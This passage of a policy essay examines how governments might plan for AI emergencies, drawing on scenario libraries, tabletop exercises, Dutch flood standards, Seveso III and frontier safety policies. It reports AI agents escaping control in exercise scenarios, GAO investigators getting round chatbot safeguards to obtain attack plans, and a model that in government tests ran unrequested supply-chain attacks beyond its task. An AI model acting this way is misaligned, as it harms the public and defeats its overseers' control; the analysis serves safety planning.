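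The ranking was fairly good, because officials expected a pandemic and one came. Their mistake was planning around a single detailed version of it. In the influenza strategy, they largely assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths, and gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine on a national scale.

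Someone planning for AI emergencies could make the same mistake. A department might rank an AI-assisted outbreak highly and write a scenario in which the attacker uses a well-known company's chatbot. Officials would then plan to ring the company, but if the real attacker had downloaded a model and run it at home, there would be no provider to ring. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method in 2023, recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how one failure leads to another.

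### Planning by response capability

The other approach is capability-based planning. American defence planners adopted it around 2000, when they no longer knew which enemy they would face and began to ask what their forces should be able to do in many different wars. For civil emergencies, governments plan around response capabilities, which are things they can do in a crisis, such as treating a sudden surge of patients, whatever its cause.

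The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, used this method after the attacks of September 2001. Officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, worked out what each would require, and published the results in 2007 as the Target Capabilities List. States and cities could compare their own capabilities with the list.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. A response capability useful only against terrorists could therefore count in up to 80 per cent of the scenarios, while one useful only in natural disasters could count in at most 20 per cent. In effect, the list treated terrorism as four times as likely as natural disasters, though nobody had said that it was. Mengesha and colleagues also say the scenarios went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed.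 The federal government replaced the list in 2011 with a shorter set of "core capabilities".

Britain now supplements its ranking with a National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team challenge the results. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only way Britain currently has to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, though it still lacks a set of AI scenarios.

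### Building a scenario library for AI

Mengesha and four colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce set out to provide those scenarios and a way to use them. They start with four classes of danger: loss of control, biological attack, cyberattack, and concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to seize or entrench control. For each class they choose three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI takes the decisive step without human approval.

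Three such features give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and built a library of 28, although one of their charts shows 29. Choosing the features in advance stops a planner from filling the library with whatever is in the news. Some bias remains, because the team chose the most severe scenario when several fitted the same combination, which skews the library towards catastrophe.

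They then list 65 response capabilities, each made up of an action and a target. For instance, the action "contain" and the target "deployment" together describe the ability to cut off a model that a company has already put into use. A rater makes five judgements about each capability in each scenario.

| Rating | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this action? | Yes (1) or no (0) |
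| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes (1) or no (0) |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes (1) or no (0) |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 (hardly) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe or lasting harm) |

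The answers depend on timing, so the rater divides the story into stages and works forward. The action counts from the earliest stage when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. For example, if an agent escapes on Monday but nobody notices until Thursday, an order to switch it off doesn't count before Thursday. To decide whether a government could improvise the action, the rater looks at the last stage before delay makes the action less effective or more harmful.

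Raters write down their reasons before giving scores. The scales are coarse because, with so few raters, a rough ranking is more reliable than a fine one.

### A small grid worked by hand

The team's main way of setting priorities is a "no-regret" rule, meant to pick out actions that help in many futures without backfiring. For a response capability, the no-regret count is:

|{s : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

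It is the number of scenarios s in which the action is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. Dividing this number by the total number of scenarios gives a share.

The grid below has four scenarios and three response capabilities. **All the ratings are invented** to show the arithmetic. S is the scenario's severity, with 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

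| Scenario | S | Convene agencies under a named lead | Cut off a deployed model | Cut off computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself to rented servers and spreads | 3 | A1 N1 E2 X1 | A1 N1 E3 X2 | A1 N1 E3 X3 |
| A chatbot helps someone release a virus | 2 | A1 N1 E2 X1 | A1 N0 E1 X2 | A0 |
| Criminals attack hospitals using a downloaded model | 1 | A1 N0 E2 X1 | A1 N0 E1 X2 | A1 N0 E1 X3 |
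| One company's agents drain bank accounts | 1 | A1 N0 E2 X1 | A1 N1 E3 X2 | A1 N0 E2 X3 |

Convening agencies meets the no-regret conditions in all four rows, so it scores 4. Cutting off a deployed model scores 2. It meets the conditions for the escaped agent and the bank thefts, but not for the other two emergencies, because in one the virus is already spreading and in the other the criminals have their own copy of the model. Cutting off computing power scores 0 because it would also shut down hospitals and businesses that use the same data centres.

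A government with other priorities can apply a different rule to the same ratings.

| Rule | Condition | Convene agencies | Cut off model | Cut off computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

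Cutting off computing power looks worthless under the no-regret rule but as good as any other option under the worst-case rule. A finance minister and a defence minister who agree on every rating could therefore still want to fund different measures if they use different rules.

The name "no-regret" is generous, because the rule accepts an X of 2, which the team calls "significant" harm. The rule also ignores D, so an action that any government could improvise counts the same as one that takes years to build. A government deciding where to spend money would need to check D as well. The worst-case rule is ambiguous, because the paper defines this kind of insurance once with S = 3 and once with S of 2 or more. Under the looser definition, the score for convening agencies in the grid rises from 1 to 2.

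### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. They did the rating themselves and also experimented with language models as raters. They describe the evidence as underpowered and the specific rankings as tentative.

Most usefully, they judged that governments would mostly have to prepare in advance for all but one of the 13. They put the gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise at 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, against 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because hospitals, laboratories and computer security teams already exist, while no public service has experience of recapturing an AI agent.

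Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule, which has a stricter test of effectiveness. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model ranked first, qualifying in 32 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the agreement between rules holds up, a government could start work before settling its attitude to risk. But the other four rules all use the same test of effectiveness, E ≥ 2, so they should be expected to give similar results.

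In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged 12 of the 13 response capabilities necessary at the same time. They infer that a government with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". The number deserves caution because their definition of "necessary" also covers actions that other necessary measures depend on, which raises the count. Partial success can also matter a great deal in a real emergency, for example if responders stop an agent in half the places it has reached.

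One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable response capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work.) The team thinks either its list has a gap or emergency response is the wrong tool for that problem.

A full exercise would require 9,100 judgements from each rater, because 65 response capabilities in 28 scenarios make 1,820 combinations, and each combination needs five ratings. The results would show only which capabilities governments need, so somebody would still have to check which ones each country has. The method also sets no triggers for action. Two of the team's recommendations need few enough resources to carry out before better data are available: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking that it has working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators.

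### What hand-picked scenarios are good for

Most earlier work on AI emergencies used a few scenarios that the writers chose themselves. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues used three, each about a different danger. For each, they named the threat, described a plausible scenario, listed ways to detect and respond to the danger, and looked for gaps. Because the paper covers three dangers, Mengesha and colleagues are unfair to class it with work that goes deep on one kind of danger and ignores the rest. However, nobody can tell from three chosen scenarios how often a response capability would be useful.

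But a detailed story can reveal things that a grid would miss. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, some of the company's employees are alarmed by the new system and could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline to solve this problem. A rater giving "detect" a score of 2 might never have thought of those employees. So it makes sense to use a broad library to decide what to build and a few detailed stories for rehearsals.

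### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding crisis and participants say what they would do. These exercises are inexpensive, and in an afternoon participants can discover that two agencies both think they are in charge, or that both are counting on the same ten specialists. But discussion alone cannot establish whether the emergency phone number works at three in the morning, or whether a cloud company can cut off one customer without disconnecting a hospital. Emergency services test such things with drills, in which staff carry out a single task, and full-scale exercises, in which people and equipment are actually deployed.

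CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. The exercise dealt with a cyber incident involving an AI system, and CISA drew on it for a playbook on voluntary information-sharing published in January 2025.

RAND, an American research organisation, has since run a much larger series of exercises called Day After AGI. It has run hundreds of them, according to its page on the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the group responsible. Rich Girven, who writes about the series, says its aim is to prepare rather than predict.

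*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

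The participants' biggest difficulty was not knowing who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue agent, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

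They also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but did not know which those were, who operated them or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many thought the government would need AI companies' help to analyse a hostile model quickly, because most of the experts work at those companies. These findings are specific enough that an official could start listing the machines and their operators tomorrow.

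The exercises are weaker evidence about how a government would behave. Smith and colleagues count 17 current or former officials among the 50 participants, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. Many participants concluded that an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible, but in the script, the agents spread across the world's networks before anyone could act.

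Other exercises have covered different dangers and countries. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten runs in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to design. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members while criminals misused a fictional AI model. The government had backed the model, so the officials faced a political problem as well as a security one. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

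### What the AI companies are planning for

In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for a catastrophic AI incident. Several insiders expected one within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack on banking, the internet, power or water. Their scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from a test environment, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*.

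AI labs are reportedly planning for the fallout from a catastrophic AI event. By NDTV's account, executives are mainly discussing how the public and politicians would react and how to influence the laws that might follow. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* says the planning focuses on educating Congress. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares this planning with the Pentagon's war games, but the comparison goes too far because the labs are reportedly preparing mainly for the politics of a disaster, which is quite different from preparing to stop one.

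OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. These responses don't show whether either company has practised with the outsiders it would depend on, such as cloud providers and the police. Some security specialists doubt the worst case, including the technology chief of the security company Expel, whom Entrepreneur quotes as calling the idea of agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

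### The chatbot tests and first responders

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get four popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to help plan attacks in the United States, without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The safeguards on all four provided some resistance, but the investigators got round them each time and had usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO released the report on 18 November without the prompts or the methods.

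GAO judged the terror plans it got from four AI chatbots largely viable. Experts who reviewed them for GAO thought the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). But one plan was set for a date when no event was on, and others had inaccurate maps or did not account for physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

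The tests do not show how much the chatbots added. GAO said that the details were not new and that many were on the internet, but that the chatbots had cut weeks or months of planning to hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO did not compare this time saving with what an ordinary web search would achieve. When Anthropic raised the point, GAO replied that measuring speed was outside the scope of its work. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and they ran only one test per chatbot, which is too few to compare the chatbots with each other. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra model refused more of the same requests, but the company ran that check itself.

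Fire and ambulance crews already know these kinds of attack, so they need practice treating mass casualties more than they need a special plan for AI. GAO's two scenarios would be worth combining in one exercise, since a hospital receiving casualties also needs electricity.

Police and intelligence officers may have more to change. They often catch plotters while they are planning, when they ask around, visit targets and make mistakes. If AI shortens that period, officers will have less time to notice, and more people may attempt an attack. Officers also should not count on AI companies to alert them. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

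### Telling a real exercise from a ceremonial one

Unlike in many exercises, the people being tested by GAO could fail and did not know the test was coming. In a ceremonial exercise, everyone knows roughly how it will end. Senior officials send their deputies, the scenario stops before the hardest decision, and the report praises the participants' cooperation.

Governments can fail to act on the problems an exercise reveals. In 2016 British officials held Exercise Cygnus, on pandemic influenza, and Exercise Alice, on a coronavirus called MERS. Alice raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, which the country lacked four years later. Many of the recommendations from Cygnus had not been completed when COVID-19 arrived. The Covid-19 Inquiry therefore recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also said that governments should publish the findings of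 any civil emergency exercise within three months and a plan of action within six.

Anyone judging an AI exercise can ask to see that plan of action. It should say who will fix each problem and by when, and a later exercise should test the fixes. The attendance list also matters, because a government learns little from an exercise if the people who would make the decisions weren't there. RAND's sessions are useful research, but no agency has to act on the findings.

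Some of the most important tests don't require gathering people in a room. For the AI-assisted outbreak, an observer could ask a hospital doctor to phone the state warning centre late at night and report a suspicion that a chatbot was involved, then time how long it takes to reach someone at the developer who can save the records.

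## Preventing disasters by setting conditions on dangerous work

Governments usually allow dangerous activities under certain conditions rather than ban them outright. They might require a minimum strength for the dike around a low-lying town, or regular inspections of a chemical plant. AI companies have adopted a similar idea in their frontier safety policies, although they mostly write the conditions themselves.

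### How the Dutch decide how strong a dike must be

The Netherlands bases its flood protection on the risk of death it is prepared to accept. The country's flood protection programme, the Delta Programme, aims to ensure that by 2050 at the latest, nobody behind the dikes has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

Dutch engineers work backwards from that number to the dike. They calculate one person's yearly risk like this:

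individual risk = flood probability × mortality × (1 − share evacuated)

Mortality here means the chance that a flood kills someone who is still in the area. Rearranging the formula gives the highest flood probability a dike may have:

maximum flood probability = (1/100,000) ÷ (mortality × (1 − share evacuated))

Past floods killed roughly 1 in 100 of the people exposed to them. If nobody can leave in time, the highest allowed yearly chance of a flood is therefore 1 in 1,000. In a small, deep polder (enclosed land below the water level), the water rises fast and mortality can reach 1 in 10, so the limit tightens to 1 in 10,000. If 90 per cent of the residents could get out first, the limit would return to 1 in 1,000.

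This minimum determines the standard for about a third of the dike segments. For most of the others, a stricter standard makes economic sense. Economists calculate it by minimizing the combined cost of strengthening the dike and expected flood damage, counting each death as €6.7 million. Six segments in the south-west have stricter standards because a breach there could kill an unusually large number of people at once.

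Engineers then divide the permitted probability among the ways a dike can fail. If the standard is 1 in 1,000 per year and they give a tenth of it to landslips on the inner slope, the yearly chance of a flood from that cause must stay below 1 in 10,000. This turns a political decision about acceptable deaths into a requirement that a contractor can build to.

Building flood defences to the required standard takes decades. The Dutch Delta Programme says most of the main defences do not yet comply. About 80 per cent of the 9 million people living behind them had the basic level of protection in 2020, and the programme expects this to rise to only about 82 per cent by 2029.

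### How protection draws people into danger

A levee can encourage people to build on the land behind it. Suppose a levee cuts the expected flood loss for 1,000 houses from $600,000 to $300,000 a year. If builders then add another 1,000 houses because the land seems safe, the expected loss returns to $600,000 a year, and a flood that gets past the levee will cost $120 million instead of $60 million.

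Ding, Lin and colleagues measured this levee effect across the contiguous United States in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023). They combined a national database of levees with decades of yearly land-cover maps and aligned the records by the year each levee was built. After construction, urban growth on the protected flood plains sped up by 62 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the surrounding counties.

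The comparison with the county matters because some of these places were growing anyway, but it doesn't prove that the levees caused the extra growth. A town may build a levee because developers already have plans for the land. In an article about the study, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the team also acknowledges that it measured urban expansion, not the resulting flood risk.

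The levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws that restricted building on flood plains. If they are right, a government can avoid the effect by controlling what people build as well as protecting them from floods.

Something similar could happen with AI. A company might give an agent access to its payroll because the developer has published a reassuring safety policy, and a failure would then do more damage. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens, but a regulator who looks only at the model's safeguards would miss it.

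### What a chemical plant must prove

European chemical law covers both the plant and the land around it. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually known as Seveso III, applies to any site that holds at least a set quantity of a dangerous substance. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with 25 tonnes is in the upper tier, which has stricter duties. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal, 150 kilograms is enough for the upper tier.

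Operators can't avoid the European Union's rules by keeping slightly less than the threshold quantity of several substances. They must divide the quantity of each substance by its threshold and add the results for substances with the same type of hazard. If the total is at least 1, the plant is in the tier those thresholds define. The upper-tier thresholds are 25 tonnes for chlorine and 100 tonnes for bromine, so a plant with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 50 tonnes of bromine gets 15/25 + 50/100 = 1.1. This puts it in the upper tier, although neither substance would do so alone.

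An upper-tier operator must write a safety report that identifies the major accidents that could happen on the site and shows that the operator has taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their consequences. The report must also cover the design and maintenance of equipment, show that an internal emergency plan exists, and give the authorities enough information to plan for the area outside the site. The operator of a new plant must submit the report before construction or operation begins. Operators must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new knowledge, including lessons from near misses, justifies a review.

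The operator must be able to show at any time that the safety measures are in place. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the national authority has ranked its sites by hazard and set a different schedule. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must forbid the site, or the dangerous part of it, to operate, though the operator can appeal.

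Seveso III also requires governments to keep suitable distances between these plants and homes, public buildings and, where possible, major roads. This addresses the chemical industry's version of the levee effect, in which a safe plant becomes more dangerous if a town expands towards it.

The authorities have used their power to refuse. From 2019 to 2022, nine countries closed all or part of 67 sites because of seriously deficient safety measures, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). These were 0.6 per cent of the about 11,000 sites under the directive.

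It is harder to say whether the directive has reduced accidents. The Commission's database lists 87 events for the four-year period, of which 62 were major accidents, 24 were near misses and one was an "other" event. That is between 15 and 16 major accidents a year, or about one for every 700 sites. The Commission reports an average of 22 major accidents a year, down from a longer-run average of just under 30, but it seems to have got 22 by dividing all 87 events by four.

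Even that number is provisional. The count of major accidents falls from 24 in 2021 to 6 in 2022, but countries can take up to two years to report an accident, and the database leaves out those still under investigation. Hollá and Kočkár, who examined 124 accident reports from general chemicals manufacturing between 2000 and 2023, credit Seveso III with a significant reduction, "particularly in recent years", but those years also have the most missing reports. Every large plant in the EU has to comply, so there are no similar European plants without the rules for comparison. Major accidents are uncommon at these sites, but the figures don't show how much of that is due to the directive.

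### The AI counterpart

A frontier safety policy follows the pattern "if a model can do X, we will have precautions Y in place". Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called commitments of this kind "if-then commitments" in 2024. He argued that they let people prepare for a danger without first agreeing on whether it is close. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, with help from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025.

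Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a threshold works. The company's policy required a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To see how close a model is to such a threshold, developers ask it specialist questions, give it long tasks to carry out with software tools, and run uplift studies with human volunteers. Suppose 50 per cent of the volunteers with access to the model produce a workable plan, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. The model has then added 30 percentage points. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference is too much, and how well a written plan predicts what the person could do in a laboratory.

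Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These protections guarded the model's weights more closely against theft and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers.

So Anthropic acted on its doubt without waiting for proof of danger. This is close to the principle behind Seveso III, under which the operator has to show that the plant is safe. Unlike a Seveso operator, though, Anthropic itself chose the threshold, ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided which protections were enough.

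### Where the policies would fit in China

Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies could cover the first two phases of China's emergency system. For prevention and preparedness, a developer would set out its thresholds and the measures for each before any model reaches one. For monitoring and early warning, it would regularly test whether its models were approaching a threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare this testing to the way China's earthquake agency watches for tremors.

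Zhang and colleagues' proposal builds on procedures that Chinese developers already follow. Before offering a model to the public, a provider must register it, file documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and pass an assessment covering 31 security risks. The proposal would add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment and require providers to file a frontier safety policy with several thresholds above the current model's level. China would not need a new agency, and the regulator would be able to refuse a model by withholding registration.

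Twenty companies, three of them Chinese, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none of the Chinese companies had done so by the time of the paper. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

The comparison with earthquakes is weaker. A seismometer detects an earthquake that has already started, whereas a capability test measures what a model could do if someone misused it. This is more like weighing the chlorine in a tank. Such tests are useful for prevention but can't warn that an attack is under way, so the monitoring phase would still need people to watch how customers and agents use the models. Zhang and colleagues include such monitoring in their wider list of measures.

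Registration would also come too late for an agent that escapes during training or internal use, because it applies when a company offers a model to the public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies work best against foreseeable, measurable risks and depend on good tests and on companies keeping their word.

### Who sets the limit and who can refuse

The table compares a Seveso safety report with a frontier safety policy under California's SB 53, and with the Chinese scheme that Zhang and colleagues propose.

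| | Seveso safety report | Frontier safety policy in California | Proposed Chinese scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | EU law, in tonnes | The developer | The developer or the regulator |
| Who checks? | The operator, then government inspectors | Mainly the developer | The developer, which reports its results to the regulator |
| Who can refuse? | The national authority, which must act if safety is seriously deficient | The developer | The regulator, by withholding registration |

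SB 53 gives the Californian policies some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the policies they publish. But a developer can comply by setting a high threshold and keeping to it, whereas a chemical company with 30 tonnes of chlorine cannot set its own threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat stricter. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must define tiers of risk by what their models can do. They choose the tiers themselves, but at least one must lie beyond the abilities of current models, and they must estimate when their models will reach it. These estimates give the authorities time to prepare, which a tonnage limit does not.

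Regulators have left this to developers for practical reasons. Testing a model is less repeatable than weighing a tank, because the result depends on how skilfully the testers question the model and what tools they give it, and some models can detect that they are being tested. A fixed legal limit could also be out of date within a year. These are good reasons to let specialists revise the thresholds often, but those specialists could just as well work for a regulator.

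### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's reason, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, was a collective action problem. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the rivals still build the dangerous models, and the most cautious company has less influence over those models. This is a serious argument, and it would also apply to a chemical company that spent heavily on safety while its competitors did not. The EU dealt with the problem by binding all the companies at once.

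METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that once there were no longer thresholds that a model had either crossed or not, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The episode badly damages the case for voluntary policies because of its timing. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as models became strong enough that it might have to pause. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the law should require such policies. A legal requirement would help only if it also prevented a company from weakening its policy when the policy became inconvenient.

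### OpenAI releases a model it rated Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

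The rating did affect how OpenAI released Astra. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI applied the Critical label despite having good commercial reasons to avoid it, which counts in favour of the framework.

But much then depends on the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's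 *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These figures show how much the safeguards have to block. They are not failure rates for the product, because customers use the model with its safeguards on.

The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, and had no power to delay it. OpenAI had decided on its own that the safeguards were good enough. Later in September, the company also decided on its own to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That decision was sensible, but a system of prevention also has to work when a company makes a bad decision.

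### Making the same misuse do less damage

Even good conditions on developers will not stop every attack, because some people will get around the safeguards and others will use downloaded models that have none. Mitigation, often called societal hardening in discussions of AI, means changing the likely targets so that the same misuse does less harm. The Dutch do this for floods by controlling where people build and by planning evacuations, in case a dike fails.

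Hospitals and other organisations can do a lot to limit the harm from cyberattacks with ordinary measures. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, although Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. A hospital that installs such fixes quickly removes the flaw before intruders can use it. If it also keeps its scanners and office computers on separate networks, an intruder who gets into one network can't reach the other. Offline backups shorten the time needed to restore records, and staff who have practised working on paper can keep treating patients in the meantime.

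Controls on materials can make biological misuse harder. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Laboratories can control access to their pathogen stocks. These steps are technically prevention, because they may stop an attack, but they belong with hardening because they don't depend on the model. If a virus were released anyway, good ventilation and a supply of masks in hospitals would reduce the damage.

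Like the all-hazards approach, hardening protects against many kinds of threat. A hospital with working backups is better protected against criminals, whether or not they use AI, and against a burst pipe in the server room. Hospitals can therefore pay for hardening without first agreeing on how dangerous the next AI model will be.

Hardening is slow, however. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated one Critical seven months later, while a hospital may keep a scanner with outdated software for ten years or more. The cost falls on thousands of hospitals, water companies and laboratories that have no share in the developers' profits. Giving defenders access to a powerful model before the general public can narrow this gap, but only if the smaller organisations have someone with the time to use it. Hardening is also less effective against an agent that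 has escaped its developer's control, because the agent can search for targets that nobody has strengthened.

### Setting a standard without an accident rate

The Dutch calculation requires an accepted level of risk and an estimate of how often a dike of a given strength will fail. Parliament can choose the level of risk. Engineers estimate the failure rate using long records of water levels and tested models of how dikes give way. They still have to extrapolate from these, since nobody has 10,000 years of measurements.

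A government could choose an accepted risk for AI in the same way. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook page, gives limits on one person's yearly risk that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 across various fields. But nobody can say how likely a model with a particular test score and set of safeguards is to contribute to a catastrophe, so there is no way to check a model against such a limit. A developer may have ten times more protection than it needs, or ten times less, and neither the developer nor a regulator could tell. They also can't work out whether the next million dollars would do more good if spent on the model's safeguards or on hospital backups.

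The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose twelve developers have each run frontier models for three years without a catastrophe, which makes 36 company-years. If each company had a yearly chance p of causing one, and the years were independent, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁶. That stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 8 per cent, so this record can rule out only yearly risks above about 8 per cent per company with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out anything above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 company-years without a catastrophe.

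The years are not really independent either. Chemical plants mostly fail one at a time, but millions of copies of a model share the same flaws, and an attacker who finds a way round its safeguards can use the same method on every copy. The number of users matters too. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that causes 0.01 deaths a year when 1,000 people own one and 100 deaths when 10 million do. Each driver's risk is the same, but most governments would accept only the smaller death toll. A popular AI model can reach 10 million users in weeks.

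Seveso III is a better guide here than the Dutch dikes, because the EU acted without needing to know each plant's accident rate. It set thresholds at the quantities of dangerous substances that could cause a serious accident, and an operator that crosses one must justify its operation to an authority that can forbid it. Governments could require the same of AI developers now. They would still need an accident rate to tell whether the rules were working. Developers could start by measuring control incidents and near misses per hour that their agents run, since a raw count will rise as agents become more common even if each one is getting safer.

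## Giving warning: who must tell whom, and how fast

Even good safeguards sometimes fail, and people in danger then depend on a timely warning. A warning passes through five steps. Someone detects a problem, works out how serious it is and notifies an authority, which decides what to do and may alert the public. Delays at each step add up, so a rule requiring a report within three days does little to speed up the warning if nobody notices a break-in for two months.

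Health officials and nuclear regulators have worked out these steps in the most detail, in each case after a warning that came late.

### Four questions about an outbreak

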